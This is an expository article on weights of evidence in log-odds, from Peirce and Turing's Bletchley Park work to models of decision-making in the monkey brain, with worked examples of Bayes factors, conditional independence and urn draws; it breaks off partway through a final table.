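# Adding up evidence in log-odds, and whether the brain does it

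## Odds, log-odds and the laboratory study of decisions

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis after an observation. Its usual form involves multiplying and dividing probabilities, but when it is written in terms of the logarithm of the odds, it only requires addition. Each observation adds a number, called its weight of evidence, to a running total that measures how much more probable one hypothesis is than another. British codebreakers kept such totals on paper during the Second World War. Neuroscientists later used the same arithmetic to model how people and animals make simple decisions about what they see.

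### Bayes' theorem for two hypotheses

Take two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, exactly one of which is true, and an observation E. The theorem gives the probability of H₁ once E is known:

P(H₁ | E) = P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) / P(E)

The vertical bar reads "given". P(H₁) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the observation. P(E | H₁) is the likelihood, the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true. P(H₁ | E) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis afterwards. The denominator P(E) is the normalising constant, the total probability of the observation over both hypotheses:

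P(E) = P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) + P(H₂) × P(E | H₂)

Dividing by it makes the two posteriors add up to one.

In his 1985 survey *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good used the example of a die that is either fair or loaded to give a six one third of the time. Suppose that one die in ten is loaded and that the first throw gives a six. The likelihood of a six is 1/3 for a loaded die and 1/6 for a fair one. The normalising constant is 0.1 × 1/3 + 0.9 × 1/6, or about 0.183, so the posterior probability that the die is loaded is 0.033/0.183, or about 0.18.

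### Odds, likelihood ratios and weights of evidence

The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its rival. When the rival is simply the negation of the hypothesis, a probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p). The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Bayes' theorem then takes a shorter form:

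posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

For the die, the prior odds on "loaded" are 1/9 and the likelihood ratio of a six is (1/3)/(1/6) = 2. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of 2/9, a probability of about 0.18 as before, without needing a normalising constant.

The logarithm of the odds is the log-odds, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the weight of evidence. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the rule becomes, in Good's words, "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". The log-odds are zero when the two hypotheses are equally probable, positive when the first is more probable, and negative when it is less probable. A throw that is not a six has a likelihood ratio of (2/3)/(5/6) = 4/5, whose logarithm is negative, so it is slight evidence against the die being loaded.

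This recipe assumes that each hypothesis fixes the probability of every observation. If a hypothesis leaves something open, such as how heavily the die is loaded, its likelihood is an average over the possibilities. Statisticians call the ratio of such averages a Bayes factor, and its logarithm is the weight of evidence.

The unit of log-odds depends on the base of the logarithm. Natural logarithms give nats, and base-10 logarithms give bans. A deciban is a tenth of a ban, and one nat is about 4.34 decibans.

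| Probability | Odds | Log-odds in nats | Log-odds in decibans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1/99 | −4.60 | −20.0 |
| 0.10 | 1/9 | −2.20 | −9.5 |
| 0.33 | 1/2 | −0.69 | −3.0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 5/4 | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| 0.67 | 2 | 0.69 | 3.0 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.39 | 6.0 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 2.20 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 | 20.0 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 6.91 | 30.0 |

Decibans are convenient for mental arithmetic because likelihood ratios of 2, 4, 5, 8, 10 and 20 are close to 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 13 decibans. In the die example, a six adds 3 decibans to the log-odds that the die is loaded, and any other face subtracts about 1.

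Equal steps in probability are not equal steps in log-odds. Good used this against philosophers who proposed to measure support by the change in probability. Moving from 1/2 to 3/4 and moving from 3/4 to 1 are both changes of 1/4. The first takes 4.8 decibans of evidence, but no finite amount of evidence is enough for the second, because it ends in certainty.

### From Peirce to Bletchley Park

Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, trace likelihood ratios to Johann Lambert in 1760 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1777. The logarithm and the phrase "weight of evidence" came into the subject a century later. In *The Probability of Induction* (*Popular Science Monthly*, April 1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined the "chance" of an event as the ratio of favourable to unfavourable cases. He wanted a measure of belief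 that would be zero at an even chance, grow without limit towards certainty and become negative when the chance falls below even. He also required that two independent arguments for the same conclusion should together produce a belief equal to the sum of the beliefs that each would produce alone. The logarithm of the chance meets all these requirements.

Peirce's example used two independent methods for answering yes-or-no questions, one correct 81 times in 100 and the other 93 times in 100. Their odds of being right are 81/19 and 93/7. When the methods agree, the odds that they are right are the product, about 57 to 1. On the later deciban scale, the two values are 6.3 and 11.2, which add up to 17.5.

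Scholars have disputed whether Peirce had the modern quantity, and Good changed his mind about it. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, credited Peirce with the logarithm of the Bayes factor. In the draft of his later survey, Good said that Peirce had missed the correct definition because of a mistake. The philosopher Isaac Levi agreed that Peirce had made a mistake but located it elsewhere. In the reply printed with the survey, Good finally concluded that Peirce had used a special case of weight of evidence, though not in Bayesian terms.

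In *Peirce, Pedigree, Probability*, Stewart and Sterkenburg use modern notation and read Peirce's chance as the posterior odds, the odds on a hypothesis given the evidence. A weight of evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which the evidence changed the odds. The logarithm of Peirce's chance equals this weight only if the prior odds are even, so "special case" seems a fair description. With other prior odds, multiplying Peirce's chances can go badly wrong. Suppose the prior odds are 1/9 and two independent observations each have a likelihood ratio of 10. Either observation alone gives posterior odds of 10/9, and the product of the two is about 1.2. The correct answer is 1/9 × 10 × 10, or about 11, because the prior should be counted once and Peirce's product counts it twice.

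Peirce did not endorse the thermometer as a full account of belief. He made the best case he could for treating probability as degree of belief, and then attacked it. Suppose one person has drawn ten beans from a bag and another has drawn a thousand, and half of each sample is white. Each has an even chance of drawing a white bean next, but the second person knows far more about the bag. Peirce concluded that a proper state of belief needs two numbers, one for the probability and one for the amount of knowledge behind it. Kasser (2016), in *Two Conceptions of Weight of Evidence in Peirce's Illustrations*, finds two kinds of weight in Peirce's article. Net weight is the balance of evidence for and against, and gross weight is the total amount of evidence, whichever way it points. The economist John Maynard Keynes later developed the idea of gross weight. Good had little patience with it and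 compared it to weighing the documents on which the evidence is printed. Here "weight of evidence" always means the net weight.

Alan Turing came to the same arithmetic in 1940 or 1941 at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, apparently without knowing of Peirce. He called the likelihood ratio the "factor in favour" of a hypothesis. Good, his main statistical assistant in 1941, once told him that the idea was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem. According to Good, Turing replied, "I suppose so." Turing also introduced the ban and the deciban, modelling the deciban on the decibel in acoustics.

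The work concerned Enigma, the cipher machine of the German navy. On a given day, the machines' starting configurations for each message differed only in the positions of three rotors, which allowed 17,576 possibilities. The codebreakers wanted to find pairs of messages that had come from machines in the same configuration. The neuroscientists Gold and Shadlen (2002) explain the principle in *Banburismus and the Brain* with a simplified test. The codebreaker writes one message under the other and compares them letter by letter. If the configurations differed, two letters in the same column match about once in 26, as random letters would. If the configurations were the same, the letters match whenever the original German letters match, which is about once in 13.

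A match therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of "same configuration" and adds 3 decibans. A mismatch has a ratio of (12/13)/(25/26) = 0.96 and subtracts about 0.18 of a deciban. Eight matches in a hundred columns give a total of nearly 8 decibans, a factor of about 6 in favour. Four matches give −5 decibans, a factor of about 3 against. Even when the configurations are the same, about one in five comparisons of this length will have five matches or fewer, and the total will wrongly favour different configurations. Turing estimated the procedure's value in advance by calculating its expected weight of evidence, and Good recalled that the spread around this average was disconcertingly large.

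The codebreakers called the procedure Banburismus, after the town of Banbury, where printers produced tens of thousands of the sheets on which the staff entered their decibans. The ban is also named after the town. At first, entries had one decimal place, as in 3.6. Good proposed rounding to the nearest half-deciban, which lost little accuracy and saved much writing and eyestrain.

Coarse rounding did little harm partly because people cannot judge evidence very finely. In his 1985 survey, Good took a deciban to be about the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive. In 1979 he had put it at "a deciban or half-deciban". One deciban of evidence raises a probability of 50 per cent to about 56 per cent, but raises a probability of 99 per cent only to about 99.2 per cent. Good's figure is a rule of thumb, modelled on the claim that a decibel is about the smallest audible difference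 in loudness, and he cited no experiment for it.

Good published the theory in 1950 in his book *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, but Turing's part in it stayed secret until the 1970s. Working separately, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys had published one part of it, the odds form of Bayes' theorem, in 1921, and Jeffreys went on to build a general method of testing hypotheses on it. In *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, a paper that the US National Security Agency released in 2011, Good also credits Turing with the idea of adding up weights until the total crosses an upper or a lower threshold. Abraham Wald independently worked out the mathematics of this procedure.

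### Neurons, area LIP and the random-dot task

Neurons communicate by spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. Experimenters usually describe a neuron's activity by its firing rate, the number of spikes per second. The rate depends on the stimulus, but even when the stimulus stays the same, it varies from moment to moment and from one presentation to the next. A single measurement of the rate is therefore an uncertain clue to the stimulus, much like a single pair of letters at Bletchley Park.

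An observation is evidence only in relation to a hypothesis. Gold and Shadlen (2007) compare sensory activity to hair at a crime scene, which is evidence only so far as it bears on some proposition about the crime. Suppose a certain firing rate occurs 12 per cent of the time when a pattern moves upwards and 6 per cent of the time when it moves downwards. That rate then provides about 3 decibans of evidence for "up". If the question were about the pattern's colour, the same rate might provide no evidence.

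Many neurons in the visual and motor parts of the brain signal a stimulus or a planned eye movement only for one region of space, called the neuron's response field. In the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the monkey's parietal cortex, many neurons fire before the animal moves its eyes to a target in their response field. Some keep firing through a delay between the target's appearance and the time when the animal may look at it. Neurons in the visual areas, by contrast, mostly follow the stimulus as it changes. A running total of evidence has to outlast the observations that went into it, so LIP, with its persistent firing, was a natural place to look for one.

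Much of the research uses a single task. A monkey fixes its gaze on a point on a screen, and two targets appear, one for each possible direction of motion. A cloud of flickering dots then appears between them. At any moment some fraction of the dots, called the coherence, moves together in one direction while the rest move at random. The monkey judges the direction, for example up or down, and reports it by moving its eyes to the corresponding target. Typical coherences are 0, 3.2, 6.4, 12.8, 25.6 and 51.2 per cent. The direction is obvious at 51.2 per cent, but at 0 per cent there is no net motion, so the monkey can only guess.

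In some versions, the experimenter sets how long the dots stay on and may impose a delay before the answer. In the response-time version, the monkey answers whenever it is ready, so the experimenter can measure both the choice and the time it took.

The task suits the study of accumulation because its evidence arrives as a stream of weak, noisy samples whose strength the experimenter controls. Each answer is also tied to a particular eye movement, so an experimenter can place one target inside the response field of an LIP neuron and the other outside it, then record from that neuron while the monkey decides. But the link to eye movements makes the recordings ambiguous. An LIP neuron that fires more strongly as a choice approaches may be helping to weigh the evidence, or it may only reflect preparation for a movement that other parts of the brain have already selected.

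Behaviour in the task gives some reason to think that the animal adds up evidence. Shadlen and Gold (2004) report that accuracy was perfect after about 200 milliseconds of viewing when the motion was strong, but kept improving up to 700 milliseconds when it was weaker, as if the information from each tenth of a second were added to what had come before. But longer viewing would also help an animal that waited for one unusually clear moment and ignored the rest. Even an animal that did add might be adding raw neural activity, and unlike a total in decibans, that total would not by itself determine the probability of being right.

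Gold and Shadlen explicitly compared the brain's decisions to the codebreaking at Bletchley Park. They proposed that spikes from neurons preferring opposite directions of motion take the place of matching and mismatching letters, and that the eyes move when the total reaches a set level. Turing's staff wrote their totals on printed sheets, where anyone could check them. Does a brain deciding between two answers keep a similar running total?

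## Why weights of evidence add and the normalising constant cancels

A running total of weights of evidence gives exactly the same answer as Bayes' theorem. The proof uses a division and a logarithm. Giving each observation a fixed weight also requires an assumption about how the observations are related.

### From Bayes' theorem to a sum

Write the theorem for two rival hypotheses and a first observation, E₁:

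P(H₁ | E₁) = P(H₁) × P(E₁ | H₁) / P(E₁)

P(H₂ | E₁) = P(H₂) × P(E₁ | H₂) / P(E₁)

Both lines have the same denominator, because the total probability of the observation is the same whichever hypothesis is in question. Dividing the first line by the second removes it:

P(H₁ | E₁) / P(H₂ | E₁) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E₁ | H₁) / P(E₁ | H₂)]

Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper published long afterwards, reached this formula by counting people. Suppose that one man in five dies of heart failure, that two thirds of those men die in bed, and that a quarter of all other men die in bed. Out of N men, N × 1/5 × 2/3 die in bed of heart failure and N × 4/5 × 1/4 die in bed of something else. If a man died in bed, the odds on heart failure are therefore 2 to 3. The proportion of all men who die in bed, one third, is the normalising constant, and the calculation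 never uses it. (Turing added that his facts were "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate".)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the additive rule, in which the weight of evidence is added to the prior log-odds. For n observations, the product rule of probability gives the likelihood of the whole series as a chain:

P(E₁, …, Eₙ | H₁) = P(E₁ | H₁) × P(E₂ | E₁, H₁) × … × P(Eₙ | E₁, …, Eₙ₋₁, H₁)

The same holds for H₂. Dividing one chain by the other and taking logarithms gives a sum of n terms, in which the i-th term is

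log [P(Eᵢ | E₁, …, Eᵢ₋₁, H₁) / P(Eᵢ | E₁, …, Eᵢ₋₁, H₂)]

Weights of evidence add even when the observations are not independent, provided that each weight takes account of the observations before it. Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, pointed out that this rules out double counting. If someone enters the same observation twice, its probability given the first entry is 1 under both hypotheses, so the second entry has zero weight.

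**Conditional independence enters at the next step.** If earlier observations do not change the probability of later ones once the true hypothesis is given, every term loses its history:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + Σ log [P(Eᵢ | H₁) / P(Eᵢ | H₂)]

Each kind of observation now has a fixed weight, so a codebreaker can look up the weights in a table and add them in any order. Horvitz and Heckerman (2014) call this property modularity in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper that dates from the 1980s. The independence condition has to hold under both hypotheses. The statistician Herman Rubin reminded Good after a lecture that this usually requires both hypotheses to be simple. When the condition fails, the sum can be badly wrong.

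### Twenty throws of a die

Good's loaded die shows a six one third of the time. Given the type of die, the throws are independent, so a six always has a weight of 3.01 decibans in favour of "loaded", and any other face always has a weight of −0.97.

Suppose that twenty throws give ten sixes. The total weight is 30.1 − 9.7 = 20.4 decibans, a factor of about 110. If the prior odds on a loaded die were 1 to 1,000, or −30 decibans, the posterior log-odds are −9.6 decibans. The posterior odds are 0.11, so the probability that the die is loaded is 0.11/1.11, or about 0.099. The die is still about nine times more likely to be fair than loaded.

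The ordinary form of the theorem gives the same answer by a longer route:

| | Loaded | Fair |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 1/1001 | 1000/1001 |
| Likelihood of the twenty throws, in the order observed | 2.937 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.671 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Prior × likelihood | 2.934 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.668 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Divided by the total, 2.962 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.099 | 0.901 |

The log-odds calculation avoids computing the two tiny likelihoods and their weighted total. Any other factor that multiplies both likelihoods equally also cancels. For example, ten sixes can fall among twenty throws in 184,756 different orders. Someone who knew only the number of sixes would have to multiply both likelihoods by that figure, but the odds would stay the same. Avoiding the likelihoods also helps on computers, because after roughly 1,600 throws they become smaller than the smallest positive number in standard double-precision arithmetic,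 while their logarithms remain easy to store.

### Several hypotheses

With two hypotheses, converting odds back into a probability takes only a trivial normalisation, dividing the odds by 1 + odds. With more hypotheses, normalisation becomes a separate step.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes turned Good's die into a factory problem in *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a draft chapter of his book on probability. Ten machines each make one defective widget in six, on average, and an eleventh makes one in three. An inspector picks one machine's output at random and tests it. Jaynes then added a third hypothesis, with a prior probability of one in a million, that something has gone badly wrong and 99 per cent of the widgets are defective.

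Each hypothesis gets a score, the logarithm of its prior plus the logarithms of its likelihoods:

score of Hₖ = log P(Hₖ) + Σ log P(Eᵢ | Hₖ)

The difference between two hypotheses' scores is the log-odds between them, so the inspector can rank all three without a normalising constant. To get probabilities, the inspector converts each score back from a logarithm and divides by the sum of the results, which is only necessary once, after the last observation. The table shows the scores in decibans, with the probabilities in brackets, after an unbroken run of defective widgets.

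| Defective widgets in a row | One in three defective | One in six defective | 99 per cent defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.4 (0.091) | −0.4 (0.909) | −60.0 (0.000001) |
| 5 | −34.3 (0.760) | −39.3 (0.238) | −60.2 (0.002) |
| 10 | −58.1 (0.626) | −78.2 (0.006) | −60.4 (0.368) |
| 11 | −62.9 (0.364) | −86.0 (0.002) | −60.5 (0.635) |

All the scores fall as the series gets longer, because a longer series is less probable under every hypothesis. Only the differences between scores matter. Each defective widget raises "one in three" by 3.01 decibans relative to "one in six", and raises "99 per cent" by 4.73 decibans relative to "one in three". These steps stay constant because each compares two simple hypotheses, whereas the weight for a hypothesis against "any of the others" generally changes from one widget to the next.

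*A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence*, by Joseph Halpern and Riccardo Pucella, notes that the log-likelihood ratio only discriminates between two hypotheses. To cover several at once, they divide the likelihood under one hypothesis by the sum of the likelihoods under all of them. For a defective widget and Jaynes's three hypotheses, the value for "one in three" is 0.333/1.49, or 0.22. This measure doesn't use the prior probabilities, but it brings back a normalising sum, so adding another hypothesis changes the values for all the others.

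### Hypotheses with unknown parameters

The cancellation removes the total over hypotheses but not a total within a hypothesis. Suppose that "loaded" means only that the die shows a six with some unknown probability θ, and that all values from 0 to 1 are equally probable beforehand. The likelihood of the twenty throws is then the average of θ¹⁰(1 − θ)¹⁰ over those values, which is 10! × 10!/21!, or 2.58 × 10⁻⁷. Dividing by the likelihood for a fair die gives a Bayes factor of 96, or 19.8 decibans, slightly less than the 20.4 decibans for the hypothesis, fixed in advance, that θ is one third.

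This average has a simple formula, but most such averages do not. The average is also the normalising constant in a different use of Bayes' theorem, finding the probable values of θ if the die is loaded. In gravitational-wave astronomy, where a realistic signal has 15 or more unknown parameters, computing the average takes millions of likelihood evaluations and hundreds to thousands of hours of processor time (Barsode, 2026, *B-B plot*). Taking the logarithm does not reduce this computation.

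Sometimes a lower bound on the weight of evidence is enough. Good imagined an urn of 100 black and white balls from which a gambler draws one ball at a time and puts it back. Suppose that 90,000 draws give 45,300 black balls. If the urn holds 50 of each colour, a departure at least this large in either direction has a probability of only 0.0455, so a conventional test at the 5 per cent level rejects that hypothesis. But the observed count is about 400 times less probable under the best-fitting rival, an urn with 51 black balls. The probability of the count under all the rivals together is an average weighted by their priors, so it cannot exceed its probability under the best-fitting one. The draws therefore provide at least 6 nats in favour of the rejected hypothesis, whatever prior one spreads over the rivals.

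### Equal steps in log-odds

Equal weights of evidence move a probability by less and less as it approaches certainty. A weight of 9.5 decibans raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.9, but a second weight of the same size raises it only to 0.988.

If L is the log-odds in nats, the probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)), and a small change in L changes p by p(1 − p) times that amount. This multiplier is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

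The same stretching of the scale makes rare conditions hard to establish. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online tutorial, uses the example of an HIV screening test in a population where about one person in 100,000 is infected. The test is positive for 99.7 per cent of infected people and 0.2 per cent of the rest, so a positive result is worth 27 decibans. That would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 99.8 per cent, but it raises the prior of −50 decibans only to −23, a probability of about 0.5 per cent.

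### Why the logarithm of the likelihood ratio?

Good tried to derive this measure from what a measure of evidence should do, since convenience alone does not show that it is the right one. He argued that in a trial, a piece of evidence matters only through how probable it is if the accused is guilty and how probable it is if the accused is innocent. Its weight should therefore depend on those two probabilities and not on the prior probability of guilt. The weight and the prior together should determine the posterior.

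A further natural requirement is that, from any given prior, a greater weight always leads to a higher posterior. By the odds form of Bayes' theorem, two pieces of evidence with the same likelihood ratio lead from the same prior to the same posterior, so they cannot have different weights. The weight must therefore be an increasing function of the likelihood ratio.

Many functions qualify, including the likelihood ratio itself. Good selected one of them by requiring weights to add, like weights on a pair of scales. Likelihood ratios multiply, so the function φ must satisfy φ(xy) = φ(x) + φ(y) for all positive x and y. It follows that φ(1) = 0 and φ(xⁿ) = nφ(x), and the only increasing functions that satisfy the equation are positive multiples of the logarithm, where the multiple sets the unit.

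Heckerman (2013), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates*, another paper from the 1980s, assumed less at the start. He required that a single number, the update, together with the prior belief should determine the posterior belief, and that logically equivalent evidence should produce equal updates. He also required that some continuous, increasing function g should combine two successive updates into one. Three observations can be grouped in two ways, and both must give the same result:

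g(g(x, y), z) = g(x, g(y, z))

The mathematician János Aczél proved that any such function is ordinary addition after a change of scale. So in Heckerman's argument, additivity follows from requiring that the grouping of the evidence should not matter. The last requirement is that when two observations are conditionally independent, the update for one should not depend on whether the other is already known. Heckerman proved that only increasing or decreasing functions of the likelihood ratio meet all these conditions.

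Good's die is a simple test for rival measures of evidence. The die has a prior probability of 0.1 of being loaded, and two throws both land on six. A measure that ignores the prior should give each six the same value, and an additive measure should give the pair the sum of the two values.

| Measure of support for H from E | First six | Second six | Both sixes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference: P(H given E) − P(H) | 0.082 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
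| Log ratio: 10 log₁₀ [P(H given E)/P(H)] | 2.60 | 2.28 | 4.88 |
| Likelihood difference: P(E given H) − P(E given not-H) | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Likelihood difference divided by likelihood sum | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Weight of evidence, in decibans | 3.01 | 3.01 | 6.02 |

The difference and the log ratio both add, but they give the second six a different value from the first, although the throws are independent and the faces are identical. For the log ratio, this happens because P(H | E)/P(H) equals P(E | H)/P(E), so the normalising constant P(E), which depends on the prior, stays in the formula. The likelihood difference ignores the prior, but it makes two sixes weaker evidence than one. The fourth measure, which John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1952, is a function of the likelihood ratio and always ranks single pieces of evidence in the same order as the weight does,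 and its only flaw is that it does not add.

MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, attached "certainty factors" between −1 and 1 to its rules. Its designers defined a positive factor as the rise in probability divided by the largest possible rise, and a negative factor as the fall divided by the largest possible fall. Under this definition, the final probability can depend on the order of the evidence. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 2013) starts with a probability of 0.4 and applies one factor of 0.7 and one of −0.5. Applying the positive factor first gives 0.82 and then 0.41, while applying the negative factor first gives 0.2 and then 0.76. MYCIN combined factors by an approximate formula that did not depend on order, but that formula did not follow from the definition. Heckerman repaired the definition by converting both probabilities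 to log-odds, subtracting, and mapping the result to a value between −1 and 1. One version of the repair is Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure.

Horvitz and Heckerman found a related error in INTERNIST-1, another diagnostic program. Its designers asked doctors how strongly a symptom suggested a disease, which is roughly a question about the posterior probability. The program then added the answers as if they were changes in belief. Adding posteriors counts the prior again with each symptom, as Peirce's product of chances did.

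Not all philosophers have accepted the requirements. Roche's *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure* discusses José Zalabardo's argument that the likelihood ratio meets three conditions of adequacy and that the probability difference, the probability ratio and the likelihood difference do not. The main disagreement is over whether support should be independent of the prior. Someone who wants to know how far a piece of evidence moved an actual opinion has a sound reason to use the difference in probability, and Good's argument doesn't count against that use. It does show that the difference is the wrong quantity to store and reuse with a different prior. Heckerman hoped his own axioms would help critics identify the one they rejected.

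The weight of evidence does not depend on the overall prior probability of a hypothesis, although for a composite hypothesis it depends on how that probability is spread over the parameter values.

### Turing's two expectation results

Turing found two facts about averages that serve as checks on the arithmetic. The first is that the expected factor in favour of a false hypothesis is 1. Suppose that H₁ is true and the possible outcomes are E₁, E₂ and so on. The factor in favour of H₂ from outcome Eᵢ is P(Eᵢ | H₂)/P(Eᵢ | H₁). To find its average, multiply each factor by the probability of the outcome and add:

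Σ P(Eᵢ | H₁) × P(Eᵢ | H₂) / P(Eᵢ | H₁) = Σ P(Eᵢ | H₂) = 1

The proof requires that every outcome possible under H₂ is also possible under H₁. For one throw of a fair die, the expected factor in favour of "loaded" is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1, and it is still 1 for twenty throws or a thousand.

The average combines many small factors with a few very large ones, so it can equal 1, the value that means no evidence, even though more throws ought to expose the false hypothesis. In twenty throws a fair die typically gives about three sixes, which produce a factor of 0.18 for "loaded". Very occasionally it gives ten sixes and a factor of 110. Such accidents must be rare, or they would push the average above 1. Sekulovski, Marsman and Wagenmakers (2024) explain in *A Good check on the Bayes factor* that the probability of a factor of 100 or more in favour of a false hypothesis is at most 1 per cent.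 The actual probability can be much lower. Good calculated that a fair die gives ten or more sixes in twenty throws about once in 1,670 attempts.

Sekulovski and colleagues use the result to test software for composite hypotheses, where the averages over parameters are easy to get wrong. They repeatedly simulate data under one hypothesis, compute the Bayes factor for the other, and check whether the mean approaches 1. The mean approached 1 quickly when they simulated coins with unknown biases and computed the factor for a fair coin. When they simulated fair coins with 50 or 100 tosses, the mean settled at a value other than 1, even after 100,000 simulations, because the rare outcomes with enormous factors had not occurred often enough.

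In *Optimality of the Half-Order Exponent in the Turing–Good Identities for Bayes Factors*, Okada (2026) reduces the problem by taking square roots. If B is the Bayes factor for H₁ over H₂, the average of √B when H₂ is true equals the average of 1/√B when H₁ is true, and neither quantity can have a variance above 1. But incorrect software can also pass such a test. Barsode notes that a program can discard much of the data, compute a correct likelihood ratio for the rest, and still satisfy identities of this kind.

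Turing's other result is that the expected weight of evidence in favour of a true hypothesis is never negative. The proof uses the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1, which holds for every positive x. If x is the factor in favour of the false hypothesis, its average is 1 by the first result, so the average of x − 1 is 0 and the average of ln x is at most 0. The weight in favour of the true hypothesis is −ln x, so its average is at least 0. It equals 0 only if x = 1 for every possible outcome, in which case the experiment cannot distinguish the hypotheses.

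For the loaded die, the average is 1/3 × 3.01 − 2/3 × 0.97, or 0.36 of a deciban per throw in favour of the truth. For a fair die it is 0.31. Since weights add, so do their averages, and about 56 throws of the loaded die give 20 decibans on average, though individual totals vary widely. The guarantee also assumes that one of the two hypotheses is exactly right. If the die shows a six a quarter of the time, the total moves towards "loaded" by an average of about 0.03 of a deciban per throw, and enough throws will make that false hypothesis look nearly certain.

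## Conditional independence and what happens when it fails

A table of fixed weights, such as the codebreakers' 3 decibans for a matching pair of letters, gives the right total if the observations are independent given one hypothesis and also independent given its rival. For two observations, the condition is a pair of equations:

P(E₁, E₂ | H₁) = P(E₁ | H₁) × P(E₂ | H₁)

P(E₁, E₂ | H₂) = P(E₁ | H₂) × P(E₂ | H₂)

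The probability of a longer series must split into a product in the same way under both hypotheses. It may do so under only one, and then fixed weights generally give the wrong answer.

### Independence with and without a hypothesis

People often call observations "independent" without saying what they are taking as given. Observations are unconditionally independent if P(E₁, E₂) = P(E₁) × P(E₂), where each probability is an average over the hypotheses. Observations can have fixed weights without meeting this condition. Good's die has a prior probability of 0.1 of being loaded. A six on the first throw makes a loaded die more probable, which raises the probability of a six on the second from 0.183 to 0.197. The throws are therefore unconditionally dependent, yet each six is still worth 3.01 decibans.

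In fact, unconditional independence usually conflicts with the condition that fixed weights need. If two observations are independent given each of two hypotheses, then P(E₁, E₂) exceeds P(E₁) × P(E₂) by

P(H₁) × P(H₂) × [P(E₁ | H₁) − P(E₁ | H₂)] × [P(E₂ | H₁) − P(E₂ | H₂)]

Unless one hypothesis is already certain, this is zero only when at least one of the observations has no weight.

Unconditional independence is not enough to justify adding fixed weights either. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins separately, and the hypothesis is that they landed the same way up. Each coin shows heads half the time whether or not the hypothesis is true, so each result has zero weight by itself. The weights add up to zero, but anyone who sees both coins knows whether the hypothesis is true. The shapes that Yang and Shadlen showed to monkeys in a later experiment are conditionally dependent for the same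 reason, but less strongly.

Independence here is a relation between probabilities, not the absence of a causal link. *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* gives the example of apple and peach crops, which do not affect each other, though news of one can change what a person expects of the other. Conversely, a scientist who has not discovered a causal link between two events may have no reason to treat their probabilities as dependent. Checking that two instruments do not disturb each other is therefore not enough to justify adding fixed weights for their readings.

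### Where the error comes from

By the chain rule, the correct weight of the second observation takes account of the first:

log [P(E₂ | E₁, H₁) / P(E₂ | E₁, H₂)]

The mistake is to replace it with a fixed weight that someone worked out for E₂ alone. To find the size of the error, define the association of the two observations under hypothesis Hₖ as

Aₖ = log [P(E₁, E₂ | Hₖ) / (P(E₁ | Hₖ) × P(E₂ | Hₖ))]

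The association is positive if the two observations occur together more often than independent ones would, and zero if they are independent. The correct total is then

weight of E₁ alone + weight of E₂ alone + A₁ − A₂

Fixed weights overstate the evidence for H₁ when the association between pieces of evidence is greater under H₂, and understate it when the association is greater under H₁. When the association is equal under both hypotheses, it cancels, and the fixed weights still add correctly. For example, two letters posted on the same day have the same postmark, which makes them dependent under any hypothesis, but this doesn't affect the total if the date is irrelevant to the question.

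For observations with only two possible outcomes, however, Heckerman and Horvitz (2013) report in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, another paper from the 1980s, that fixed updates are valid if and only if the evidence is conditionally independent given the hypothesis and given its negation. If the answer has any weight, the weights of "yes" and "no" together determine both likelihoods. Earlier evidence that leaves both weights unchanged must therefore leave the likelihoods unchanged too.

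Heckerman and Horvitz were criticising expert systems, programs that stored knowledge as rules of the form "if E, then H". Programmers liked such rules because they could add or delete one without rewriting the others, a property the paper calls syntactic modularity. Semantic modularity is the stronger property that a rule stays valid whatever other facts the system contains. The rule "if two lines are parallel, they do not intersect" has both properties. A rule that only makes a hypothesis more probable usually lacks semantic modularity, because other evidence can change how much the rule should raise that probability.

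### Balls from an urn

Heckerman and Horvitz illustrate the problem with two urns. Urn 1 holds one white ball and two black ones, and urn 2 holds two white balls and one black one. Someone receives either urn with equal probability and draws balls without looking inside.

If each ball goes back before the next draw, a black ball always has a likelihood ratio of (2/3)/(1/3) = 2 in favour of urn 1, and a white ball always has a ratio of 1/2. Without replacement, the first draw has the same ratios, but the second depends on the first. After one black ball, a second black ball has a probability of 1/2 with urn 1 and 0 with urn 2, so drawing one proves that the urn is urn 1. After a white ball, a black ball has a probability of 1 with urn 1 and 1/2 with urn 2, so it adds the usual 3 decibans.

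| Balls drawn without replacement | Total from fixed weights, in decibans | Correct total | Probability of urn 1: fixed weights | Probability of urn 1: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| White, black | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
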